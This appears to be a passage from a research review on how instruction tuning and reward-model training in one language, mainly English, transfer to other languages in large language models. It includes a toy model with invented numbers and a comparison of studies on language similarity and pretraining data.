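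*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) covers four models and six datasets. It finds that the layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that drive performance on the task.

Another approach is to train only the language-specific neurons. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that doing this in Llama 3.1 did not improve its ability to judge whether one Vietnamese sentence follows from another. Training randomly chosen neurons made no difference either, so the result doesn't show that the shared neurons matter more.

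Sharing too much of a model's representations across languages could be harmful. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) argues that transfer depends on keeping the representations of different languages distinct. Hong and colleagues made a related argument that English training works well for reward models because it disturbs their existing representations so little. A model also needs some record of the user's language to reply in it.

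The refusal experiments come closest to a direct test, because tuning strengthens refusal and a direction derived from English prompts controls it in other languages. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to tune a base model on English instructions, keep only the changes to its shared parts, and check whether its Korean answers still improve.

### A toy model of quality and language

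If a model handles quality and language separately, English training can improve one without fixing the other. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a response's score is

score = quality + language offset

where the quality part is the same in every language. The offset is +0.3 for English and −1.1 for Swahili.

| Response | Quality | Score in English | Score in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
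| Good | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The good response scores 1.5 higher in both languages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring it is σ(1.5), or 0.82, in each. The offset cancels out whenever both responses are in the same language, so a model trained only on pairs of English responses learns about quality but nothing about the offsets.

If the model captures only 30 percent of the quality signal in Swahili, the lead shrinks to 0.45 and the probability falls to 0.61, not far above chance. Reward models did about this badly or worse in Bodo and Santali.

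The offsets start to matter once the model can switch languages. An English response of quality 1.0 scores 1.3, which is higher than the good Swahili response's 0.9, even if the model understands Swahili perfectly. A Swahili speaker would then get a mediocre answer in English, although the model can write a better one in Swahili.

To correct this, the difference between the offsets only has to fall from 1.4 to below 1.0. A few examples might be enough, whereas raising the model's Swahili proficiency from 30 to 100 percent would mean teaching it much of the language. This fits the results for Llama 2, where a little multilingual data mainly fixed the reply language, but not those for PaLM 2, which improved even though it already replied in the right language.

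Real offsets also vary from one answer to the next, and the evaluators that Zhou and colleagues tested favoured lower-resource languages, the opposite of the bias in this example.

*On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern after training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on English mathematics questions alone. With extended reasoning turned off, the model's average score rose from 37.4 to 59.3 on Korean tests and from 55.5 to 66.5 on Japanese ones, about as high as with multilingual training. However, it often answered Korean and Japanese questions in English.

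Transfer also depended on the training method. With extended reasoning turned on, a standard version of the method lowered the Korean average from 63.7 to 48.5, while the modified version raised it slightly to 65.1.

### Which languages benefit most

If tuning acts on circuits that languages share, the similarity between two languages should matter little once a model can connect both to those circuits. How well the model connects a language to them should depend on how much text in that language it saw in pretraining. The evidence on similarity mostly fits this prediction, but studies seem to disagree about the effect of the amount of pretraining text.

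Mutual intelligibility made no clear difference in Shaham and colleagues' Slavic test. Slovak and Czech speakers can largely understand each other, yet Slovak was a worse source for Czech than the other languages were. Serbian and Croatian, which are also mutually intelligible, had no special advantage with each other.

Wu and colleagues tested 123 language features in their reward-model experiments, and only four were significantly related to transfer, even before correcting for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about six on average. Vietnamese, which is unrelated to English, was their best source language for English summaries with reinforcement learning.

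Both studies also found that the amount of pretraining text was a poor predictor, but Kew and colleagues concluded that it was the limiting factor. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Whose pretraining text was compared | What the scores are relative to | Did more text predict better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | The source language's | A model tuned in the target language | Only weakly (correlation of 0.22) |
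| Wu and colleagues | The source language's | A supervised model in the target language | No |
| Kew and colleagues | The target language's | Nothing (each response is rated alone) | Yes |

A language that works well as a source of training data isn't necessarily easy for a model to answer in. Shaham et al. and Wu et al. studied which source languages work best, while Kew et al. studied which target languages end up with good answers.

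The scoring method also matters. If a base model knows little Swahili, a model tuned on English and one tuned on Swahili may both write poor Swahili, and comparing them would still produce a respectable score near 50. Comparing models within the target language therefore hides most of the effect of pretraining on that language. Kew and colleagues rated each answer on its own, so a bad answer gets a low rating even if the other model's answer is just as bad.

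The range of languages differed too. Shaham and colleagues chose theirs from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data, and Wu and colleagues used only six, all fairly high-resource. Llama 2 was trained on almost no text in some of the languages that Kew and colleagues tested. Even the weak correlation of 0.22 is uncertain, because Shaham and colleagues calculated it from only 11 languages, excluding English. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

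Similarity between languages may matter more when a model has less data to learn from. Ji and Chen found that related languages helped Swahili in BLOOM, and in Dobler and colleagues' puzzles Spanish was the best outside source for French. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) suggests a possible mechanism. In the models it covers, certain neurons move text from a language's own region of the hidden states into a shared region close to English. Dutch and Italian start near the shared region, while Japanese starts far away and needs a larger shift. A model trained on plenty of Japanese text can learn to make that shift, but a model trained on little text in a language may depend on that language's resemblance to others it was trained on more.

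*Beyond Compression* (2026) reports absolute scores for three models on the same 100 mathematics problems in nine languages. Supervised training on mostly English data raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts in all eight other languages, by 4 to 49 percentage points. The largest gain was in Icelandic, from 23 to 72 percent, so a language does not need much text to benefit.

Swahili scores also improved, even though the tuning data contained no Swahili, but they remained the lowest in every model, 10 to 24 points behind the next-worst language. Swahili was already far behind before tuning, so the paper attributes the gap to pretraining, but it did not measure how much Swahili the models had seen. In the weakest of the three models, reinforcement learning then cut the number of Swahili problems solved from nine to four.
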